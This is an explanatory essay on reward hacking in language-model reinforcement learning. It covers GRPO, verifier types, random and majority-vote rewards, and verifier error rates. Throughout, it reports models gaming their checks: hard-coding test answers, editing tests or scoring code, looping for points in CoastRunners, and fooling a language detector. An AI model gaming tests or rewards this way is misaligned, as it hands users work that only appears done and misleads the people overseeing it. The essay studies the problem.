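# Reward hacking: why reinforcement learning depends on a verifier, and how models game it

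## How reinforcement learning turns a score into behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method fails when the model earns a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking. For example, suppose a developer asks a model to repair a faulty program, and automatic tests score the result. The model can raise its score by repairing the program or by satisfying only the tests, for example with code that returns the exact values the tests require and leaves the fault in place.

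*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes coding agents that hard-code answers to the tests that check their work. The US standards agency NIST cites METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which observed models trying to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. METR made these observations during evaluations, not training, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how it arose.

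Many people first encounter this worry in disputes over political bias in training, where they suspect that a model learns to please whoever grades it. The same thing might happen wherever a score stands in for a task, even when politics isn't involved.

### The training loop

A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Seen this way the model is a *policy*: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and so changes those probabilities. One round goes like this:

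1. The training software picks a prompt, such as a request to repair a program.
2. The current policy writes several responses to it.
3. A *verifier* turns each response into a number, the *reward*. The verifier may be a program, a test suite, a trained model or a person.
4. The software adjusts the parameters slightly, so that responses with high reward become more probable and responses with low reward less so.
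5. The next round starts, with the adjusted policy writing the responses.

Over many rounds, this loop can produce large gains in real ability, at least where the score closely reflects how well the model does the task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million scored responses in total. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

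Its goal has a short mathematical statement. Write x for a prompt, y for a response, R(x, y) for the reward and π_θ for the policy with parameters θ. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y drawn from π_θ(· | x).

The E stands for expected value, the average reward over prompts and over the responses the policy might give, each weighted by its probability. If the reward is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one, J is the probability that the verifier accepts. As Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, J therefore doesn't depend on what share of the accepted responses are correct and what share pass while failing the intended task.

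Suppose a policy repairs the program in 30% of its attempts, satisfies only the tests in 20%, and fails the tests in the remaining 50%. Then J is 0.5. If training turns 20 percentage points of the failures into passes, J rises to 0.7, whether the new passes are real repairs or code that satisfies only the tests.

Nobody can compute J exactly for a language model, because there are too many possible responses to list. Policy-gradient methods therefore use sampled responses to estimate which way to move the parameters. For each sample, they compute the small parameter change that would make that response more probable and multiply it by a weight that depends on the reward. They then average the results and take a small step in that direction. The simplest version averages R(x, y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x), where the gradient term is the direction in parameter space that raises the response's log-probability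 fastest.

Most methods first subtract a baseline, roughly the policy's expected score on that prompt, from the reward. The result is called the *advantage*. Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Because this requires only the verifier's score and no access to its inner workings, either a compiler or a human rater can serve as the verifier.

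### One update in numbers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the responses themselves. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically of similar size to the policy, to estimate the baseline. GRPO does without the second model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each with the rest:

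advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take eight responses to the repair request, of which the tests accept four. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, with a mean of 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. An accepted response gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The group might look like this:

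| What the response does | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Returns the values the tests expect; the fault remains | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Finds the fault, but a typing slip stops the code from running | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Leaves the program broken | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The mix of responses is invented, but any mix with four acceptances would produce the same advantages. Training reinforces the code that fools the tests as strongly as a real repair, and discourages the near miss as strongly as the hopeless attempts. In the version of GRPO that scores only whole responses, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the line with the hard-coded value as much as any other line.

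(Some derivations use a slightly larger standard deviation, dividing by N − 1 in place of N, as *SPPO* (2026) does. The advantages then come to about +0.94 and −0.94, and nothing of substance changes.)

How strongly training reinforces or discourages a response depends on how many responses in its group pass. When a fraction p of the group passes, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) for each accepted response and −√(p/(1 − p)) for each rejected one. If only one response in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with +1 if half the group had passed. This is useful when that response really solves a hard problem, but it reinforces a trick just as strongly.

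If a policy cannot solve a problem but fools the tests in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight responses will contain at least one that fools them about 8% of the time. For a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, the figure is about 47%. Shortcuts may therefore take hold first on problems that the policy finds hard, though this is inferred from the arithmetic, not measured.

If the tests accept all eight responses, or none, every reward equals the mean and comparing the rewards provides no information. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups in which its answer check marks at least one response correct and at least one incorrect.

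The full GRPO formula also includes clipping, which limits how much a single round can gain by changing the probability of any one token. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy close to a reference model. The original version also averages over the length of each response. None of these depends on whether the response is correct. The update raises or lowers the probability of the response's text, and the quality of that text affects the update only through the verifier's reward.

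DeepSeek's developers ran into a mild form of this with R1-Zero. Its reward covered the final answer and the format of the response but not language consistency, and the model drifted into mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the successor, R1, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, accepting a slight loss of performance to make the text readable.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that the probability of success under GRPO converges to a value higher than the reference model's. "Success" in the theorem means a reward of 1, so the proof supports the claim that training makes the verifier more likely to accept the model's answers. It supports the claim that those answers are more likely to be correct only to the extent that the verifier accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones.

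### Imitation, human preferences and automatic checks

Supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, trains a model without a score. Developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to predict them token by token. *DeepSeekMath* compares several training methods by the weight each one gives to a response, and for supervised fine-tuning the weight is always 1, with no reward function. A model trained this way will copy the mistakes in its examples, but it does not try out its own responses and keep the ones a checker accepts.

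Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a score derived from people's judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic recipe. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts what people would prefer. Finally, they run the reinforcement learning loop, with the reward model rating the policy's responses. Lambert stresses that the feedback applies to whole responses, whereas imitation works on the next token, and that it shows the model what to avoid as well as what to prefer. The reward in the final stage is a prediction of human approval rather than a score given by a person, and Lambert describes it as "at best a proxy objective".

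Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The name comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), in which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues describe a family of openly published models. They acknowledge that others had already used answer checks in training to improve mathematical skill, but they made such checks a regular stage in training a general-purpose model. They used roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. A correct response received a reward of 10, and any other response received 0. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the check compared the final number in the response with the known answer, so the working did not affect the reward.

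Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the 70-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 93.5%. Lambert and colleagues also found that the average score across their wider set of benchmarks tended to fall as training moved the policy further from its starting point, even where the rewarded skill improved.

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* made the approach famous. The developers trained R1-Zero without first having it imitate worked examples, and relied on rule-based rewards that matched answers in mathematics and ran test cases for code. They did not use trained reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. That is a good reason to prefer rules where they are available, but rule-based rewards can also be wrong, because a faulty program can pass a test suite.

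*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats RLHF and RLVR as two forms of one arrangement, in which an evaluator reduces what the designers want to a simpler number. On their account, the reward model in RLHF puts varied human preferences on a single scale, while the answer check in RLVR ignores how the model reached its answer. The two methods leave different shortcuts open to the model.

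### What reward hacking means

The best-known example predates this work on language models. In 2016 OpenAI was training agents to play video games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Human players usually try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that this score would reflect the aim of finishing.

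OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The learning algorithm worked as intended, but the researchers had wrongly assumed that a higher score would mean better racing.

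Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the verifier's errors. In training, it appears as reward that rises while correctness falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the proxy reward, which training uses, from the true reward, which captures what the designers want. The proxy is *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

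In the repair task, expected reward can rise while correctness falls. Suppose one policy repairs the program in 40% of attempts and passes the tests without repairing it in another 10%. A second policy repairs it in 30% and passes the tests without repairing it in another 40%. Moving from the first policy to the second raises expected reward from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers correctness from 0.4 to 0.3.

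*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy has left it with a lower true reward than a base policy chosen for comparison. The choice of definition matters in practice because the decline in true reward often comes late. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both rewards rose at first, but the true reward then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

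Suppose correctness rises from 40% to 60% during training and then falls to 50%, while reward rises throughout. The fall from 60% to 50% is the kind of change that Skalse and colleagues' definition describes. *Correlated Proxies* measures against the starting policy instead, and this run would not count as reward hacking because correctness is still 10 points higher than at the start. Neither definition covers a run in which correctness rises slowly while a growing share of the accepted programs satisfy only the tests, though anyone who received one of those programs could reasonably complain. Applying either definition also requires measuring correctness separately from the reward, which the training loop does not do.

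## What a verifier is, and whether training can do without one

Because training relies on the reward alone, much depends on the verifier. Researchers use "verifier" in two senses, and some claims about verifiers are true in only one.

In the broad sense, a verifier is any process that assigns the reward, such as a test suite, a person clicking a thumbs-up, or a program that tosses a coin. In the narrow sense, a verifier is a check that the model completed a task. This excludes the coin toss, whose result has nothing to do with the response, but includes the test suite, an imperfect verifier whose result depends on whether the program works.

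Every reinforcement learning run has a verifier in the broad sense. Experiments have tested whether a model can improve without one in the narrow sense, with some surprising results.

### The kinds of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers compare the final answer with a key. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example by testing a program or checking a formal proof. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference. All three need checking software and a trusted reference or test. The table also includes several verifiers that work without a reference answer.

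| Verifier | What it reads | What it leaves out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer | The working behind the answer | Almost nothing per response, but someone must supply the key |
| Unit tests | The program's output on chosen inputs | The program's behaviour on all other inputs | Computing time, and the work of writing tests |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the original question | Often seconds per proof, plus the work of translating the question |
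| Game rules | The moves and the final position | Anything the designers want besides winning | Very little, but few tasks are games |
| Final-state check | Files, database records or settings after an agent stops | How the agent got there, and side effects elsewhere | Building and resetting the environment |
| Reward model | The prompt and the response | Facts outside the text, and qualities missing from its training data | Collecting preferences, then running a model on each response |
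| Judge with a rubric | The response and a list of criteria | Qualities missing from the list, and facts the judge cannot confirm | Writing the rubric, then running a model on each response |
| Human rater | The response and whatever the rater has time to look up | Errors beyond the rater's expertise or patience | Wages and waiting time |

The same verifier can fit one sense or both, depending on how developers use it. A human rater who runs the repaired program to check that the model did the task is a verifier in both senses. A rater who picks the more likeable of two replies is a verifier only in the broad sense, and so is a reward model trained on such choices.

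Quick checks often depend on a lot of work done in advance. Matching an answer takes almost no computing, but someone must first have solved the problem. Thorough testing also takes effort. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks, has about 3 tests per task, while an extended version has about 105. Model-based checks shift more of the work into training itself. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier that combined rules with a model lengthened training by 25.7% compared with rules alone.

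### The argument for dependence

The argument that training depends on a verifier has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The update receives information about the quality of a response only through the reward.
2. Some process must assign the reward.
3. Therefore, that process fixes what counts as success in training.

In the broad sense, a verifier is whatever produces the reward. The reward is a number that has to come from somewhere, so reinforcement learning needs a verifier almost by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

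Experiments can illustrate it, however. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models by rewarding any response that contained the word "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote Python code in more than 99% of its answers. In that run, a response succeeded if it contained the word, regardless of what anyone thought of the mathematics.

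The narrow version makes a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning can improve a model at a task only if the reward comes from a check that the model did the task. This doesn't follow from the two premises unless the reward is also the only thing pushing the model in a useful direction. That may be false, because the update also depends on which responses the current policy tends to write and on details such as clipping. If a policy tends to favour correct answers, strengthening whatever it already favours could raise its accuracy without any check. Several training methods appear to do this.

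### Majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, trains a model on problems that have no answer key. The model answers each problem many times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Every response that gives this answer earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The verifier is an ordinary answer-matching program, but its answer key comes from the model's own responses.

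Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because even when the majority answer is wrong, a wrong response usually differs from it. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and eight responses give 15, 15, 9, 20, 7, 30, 4 and 18. The majority answer, 15, is wrong, but the six responses that differ from it are also wrong and rightly receive 0.

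That high figure can be misleading. Six of the eight rewards in this group are correct, but they do not help the model find 12, because training reinforces only the two responses that give 15, each with an advantage of about +1.73.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads over many rounds. They analyse a reward combined with a KL penalty of strength β, measured from the policy's previous version. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. If training continued to its optimum with that answer fixed as the key, p would become

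p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each such round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β = 1, for example, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates go only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the policy will still converge to always giving the majority answer, provided that the majority answer never changes and each update raises its probability.

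The formula does not include the correct answer, so training makes a policy reliably give the answer that was already its most common, whether it is right or wrong. He and colleagues call this *sharpening* and extend the analysis to other rewards that a model generates for itself.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the true answers and once with majority votes. At first, majority voting did as well as the true answers or better on three benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, which is the signature of reward hacking. They also varied four training settings across five self-generated rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable settings delayed the collapse until around step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data.

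He and colleagues describe eventual collapse as inevitable, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Most of the runs used one small model, and other models behaved differently. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, but the rewards for a small Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed more than 80% accurate throughout the run.

The amount of training data also matters. Majority-vote training remained stable for all 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but consistently collapsed with 512 or more. Training directly on the 40 problems of a mathematics test was stable too. Early reports on test-time training may have been so encouraging because they used small sets.

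In an extreme case, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which almost every initial majority answer was wrong. The model still improved on two other benchmarks. It received hardly any rewards for correct answers, so those rewards cannot explain much of the gain. The researchers suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, and that sharpening carries over to other problems where the model already favors the correct answer.

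Average accuracy can hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority-vote training in which three models, taken together, lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Yet their average accuracy held steady or rose, presumably because the models became more consistent on the problems they could still solve.

### Confidence, self-play and curiosity

Other methods reward the model for being confident. Their verifier is a formula applied to the model's own probabilities, and the formula determines how training fails.

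One version rewards the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.9, scores about 0.35, while a response of 100 such tokens scores about 0.00003. When He and colleagues trained with this reward, the answers became far too short. Two other versions penalise the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Runs with these rewards ended in repetitive text, since a phrase that has just appeared several times is easy to predict. Runs that used self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform, declined more slowly.

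To examine a confidence reward more closely, the researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. Its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, training made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred.

In self-play, a model generates its own training material, but something still has to score the results. In a board game, the rules determine who won, so they are the verifier. Self-play for language models often has one model propose problems and another solve them. In R-Zero, a system that He and colleagues describe, the proposer replaces the people who write problems. It gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and the solver's reward comes from a majority vote. The solver should therefore be open to the same sharpening as in other majority-vote training, although this is an inference from its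 reward. Absolute Zero takes its reward from running code, which gives it a verifier in the narrow sense.

Curiosity methods reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, which encourages it to explore. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) uses one such method, DEIR, as a comparison for other reward models. DEIR adds a reward for new observations, so its measure of novelty is a verifier in the broad sense. This reward can help an agent find a distant goal that it would rarely reach by chance, but novelty isn't evidence that the agent has reached the goal. An agent rewarded only for novelty could collect reward indefinitely by watching a screen of random images.

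### Random rewards

The hardest case for the narrow claim is a reward that ignores the response altogether. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards, including a coin toss. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Its accuracy then rose under every one of these rewards:

| A response earned 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
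|---|---|
| It gave the correct answer | 29.1 |
| It matched the model's majority answer from before training | 27.1 |
| It matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| It put any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A reward of 0 for every response produced no change, as expected from the mathematics of GRPO. The gains also depended heavily on the model. Under the random and wrong-answer rewards, models from the Llama family and from OLMo, a family developed by the Allen Institute for AI, mostly performed about the same or got worse.

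Shao and colleagues point out that the improvement from coin-toss rewards cannot be explained by most of the rewarded responses happening to be correct. GRPO compares each response with its group, so if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and the pushes towards and away from correct responses cancel on average.

One proposed explanation is clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in proportion to its old probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. If this explanation is right, random updates that raise and lower probabilities still strengthen the policy's common habits. One habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to write Python code as it reasoned, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of responses before training and in over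 90% afterwards, and its answers were more often correct when it did.

When Shao and colleagues made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. That increase is about 70% of the gain from random rewards, so much of the ability was probably there already. When they removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, though individual runs rose or fell by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the original paper, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation.

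Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved without clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became so large that performance dropped sharply.

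Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the model being strong relative to its training problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. They analyze a group of G responses, of which n are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct responses a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With random rewards, all of that advantage is lost on average. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if half the responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so a strong model loses less. This explains why random rewards might do a strong model little harm, but it doesn't explain why the model improves, since no signal remains on average.

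A third explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment with random and inverted rewards, among others. Gupta and Joshi report that, in this study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of the problem for 54.6% of MATH-500 when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also report that only correct rewards produced stable gains on a clean benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

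Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, fit the contamination account reasonably well. Rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The cause is still disputed, but gains on older benchmarks with these Qwen models are poor evidence that the models learned anything from a reward.

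### What training needs a check for

The random-reward results show that the narrow claim is false as stated, because a model's measured accuracy can rise substantially even when the reward contains no information about the task. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that without a check on the task, training can strengthen what a model already tends to do but can't reliably correct the model where it tends to be wrong.

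Even then, someone needs a check to know when to stop. The reward from a majority vote rises both while the model improves and while it collapses, so people can tell the two apart only by comparing the model's answers with correct ones. A paper by He and colleagues proposes using the step at which collapse occurs to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training. They say this measure needs no correct answers, yet they define collapse by comparing the majority-vote reward with a reward based on correct answers.

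A small amount of outside checking can help a lot. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the model proposed an answer by majority vote and a formal proof checker tested it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, one model scored 35.40 with this method and 35.56 with correct answers. In another study, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

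### Why checking can be easier than doing

Outside checks are practical because some tasks are much easier to check than to do. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, for example by making 90 from 3, 4, 7 and 25. With four numbers, each used once, there are 7,680 ways to write an expression, counting every order, choice of operations and placing of brackets. With six numbers there are about 31 million. Checking a proposed solution such as 25 × 4 − 7 − 3 takes only three operations, and checking one with six numbers takes five.

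The same is true of some more serious problems. He and colleagues give the example of integration, where finding a formula can be difficult but a computer can test a proposed one numerically at a sample of points, although a wrong formula could still pass if it happened to agree at those points. They also trained small Qwen models on Countdown, prompting each model to judge whether its own answers were correct. The accuracy of these rewards dropped around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the judge, then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. Training with these rewards worked better than rewarding confidence. However, their accuracy settled only somewhat above 50%, and the base model learned with just one of the two judging prompts they tried.

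He and colleagues argue that outside checks scale better because a compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. Such a program does give the same verdict on the same response, but training changes which responses the model submits. Suppose a test suite accepts a certain faulty program that the policy never writes at first. The suite may look perfect early in training and perform badly later if the policy starts writing that program, even though nobody has changed the suite.

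In many tasks, checking also loses its advantage over doing. Running a program on a few inputs is quick, but showing that it works on all inputs can be harder than writing it. To confirm that a summary omits nothing important, the checker has to read the whole document. A ten-year forecast may be easy to check, but only after ten years. Checking an essay or a piece of advice may take as much knowledge and judgment as writing it.

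Zhang collects several results on these limits. Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of true labels needed. Other researchers found that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, and that models were worse at evaluating their own answers than at producing them on three of four question-answering benchmarks. In long programming tasks, one study found that the gap in verification grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. Developers who plan to have models check other models' work therefore can't assume that checking the work is easier than doing it.

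### Game rules and proof checkers

Game rules come closest to a verifier without error. The rules of chess determine exactly which positions are checkmate, and a program can apply them without an answer key or a judgment of quality. If the intended task is to win at chess, any result the program accepts is correct unless the program has a bug. CoastRunners also had exact scoring rules, but the researchers wanted the agent to race, and it earned its points by circling the lagoon instead.

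Some verifiers, such as proof checkers, leave little room for error. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, and it rejects a proof with a missing step, however plausible or confidently worded. As He and colleagues note, a difficult theorem may take a mathematician years to prove, while Lean can check the finished proof in seconds.

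The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original question into that statement, and the kernel has no access to the question. Suppose a problem concerns whole numbers that are less than 5 or greater than 5, and the translator writes "and" instead of "or". No number is both, so the statement has no cases to cover. Lean would then accept a valid proof that all such numbers are prime, or that none are, and neither proof would answer the original question.

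Mistakes like this occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks. It reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were vacuous, like the one above, and others could not be proved even though the original problem was sound. In the study that combined majority votes with Lean proofs, software translated each answer into formal language, and 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct. The other 15.5% were wrong, even though the logic of their proofs was valid.

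Whether a valid proof of a badly translated statement counts as an error depends on the intended task. If developers want a model that proves formal statements, the proof is a success, and Lean is an exact verifier in the narrow sense. If they want a model that answers mathematicians' questions, the proof is an error that Lean accepts. To catch it, a person or a language model has to compare the formal statement with the original question. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires a judgment about meaning that Lean cannot make.

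## The errors a verifier makes

A verifier can accept a response that fails the intended task or reject one that succeeds. Lean, for example, accepts a valid proof even if the formal statement is a bad translation of the original problem. The damage from these errors depends on how often they occur and on whether the policy can learn to produce the responses that the verifier misjudges.

### Three groups of responses

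Moya and colleagues sort responses into three groups. Correct responses do the intended task and pass the check, accepted errors pass without doing the task, and rejected responses do not pass. Their analysis assumes that the verifier passes every response that does the task, but real verifiers reject some of these.

The *acceptance rate* is the share of all responses that pass, and the *hacked share* is the share of accepted responses that are errors. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses are correct and accepted, 5% are accepted errors and 75% are rejected. The acceptance rate is 25%, and the hacked share is 5/25, or 20%.

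Now suppose training raises the acceptance rate to 30%. If the hacked share stays at 20%, correct responses rise from 20% to 24% of the total. If the hacked share doubles to 40%, correct responses fall to 18% even though the verifier accepts more, which is reward hacking. Correct responses drop below the original 20% only when the hacked share exceeds one third. Moya and colleagues derive an exact condition for when the hacked share grows.

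Audits often report the false-positive rate instead, which is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. In the example, 80 of every 100 responses are wrong and the verifier accepts 5 of them, a rate of 6.25%. The verifier rejects almost 94% of wrong responses, yet a fifth of its rewards go to wrong ones because the policy writes four wrong responses for every correct one. If the policy improved to 60% correct and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the hacked share would fall to 4%, but the false-positive rate can change as the policy changes.

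### What false negatives and false positives do

In a GRPO group of eight responses with two correct, each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 if the verifier is exact. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of them, that response gets −0.38 and the other gets +2.65, so training still favours correct responses overall, though less strongly. If the verifier instead accepts both correct responses and one wrong one, all three get +1.29, and training reinforces the wrong response as much as the correct ones.

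Rule-based answer checkers mostly produce false negatives. A checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but that on average the checkers recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions they recognise 35% to 58%. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were right, and had usually been rejected because of a mismatch in language, format or notation. Correcting an ordinary checker's false negatives during training raised a model's score from 51.82 to 54.46.

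A policy can sometimes learn to avoid false negatives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case using sums with decimals. Their verifier rejected every response that a language detector classified as English, even if the answer was correct, so at first it rejected almost everything. Then a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model learned to fool the detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with an exact verifier. A policy cannot learn to avoid false negatives if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, because it then receives no useful signal there.

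When a verifier passes a wrong response (a false positive), the response earns full reward, so training gives the policy no reason to avoid it.

### Random errors

Some studies model verifier errors as random. They assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct, and that errors are independent across attempts, so the same wrong program might pass once and fail the next time.

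*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much random verifier error a training run can withstand. Let d be the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts (the hit rate) minus the share of wrong responses that it accepts (the false-positive rate). In statistics, d is known as Youden's index. A correct response earns the hit rate on average and a wrong response earns the false-positive rate, so d is the average difference in reward between a correct response and a wrong one.

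In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, the probability b of a wrong response changes at the rate

db/dt = −η · (d/σ) · b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If d is positive, b falls towards zero. If d is zero, training has no direction, and if d is negative, it makes the policy steadily worse. A smaller positive d slows learning but, in the model, doesn't change where it ends.

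Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,200 Python problems and flipping the test verdicts at chosen rates, with five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
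| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction at about the point the theory predicts. After 1,410 steps, however, every noisy setting was still behind the exact verifier, so the results do not confirm that training with a noisy verifier eventually catches up. Rad and colleagues leave open what would happen in longer runs.

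The two settings with d = 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. At the start, the verifier with a 30% hit rate accepts only 3.8% of responses, but all of them are correct. The verifier with a 70% false-alarm rate accepts 74% of responses, and about 83% of those are wrong. The second verifier's rewards vary more, which makes σ larger, so by the formula learning should begin less than half as fast with it. Rad and colleagues instead point to the theory's late-stage convergence rates, but those rates favour a verifier with no false negatives, which is the opposite of what they measured.

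*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also studied random errors in programming tasks. Zhang cites it as showing that training tolerates up to 15% random noise with little loss. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and, with a chosen probability, inverted every test result for a whole group of responses. Average scores late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free runs at rates up to 20%, were about 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%.

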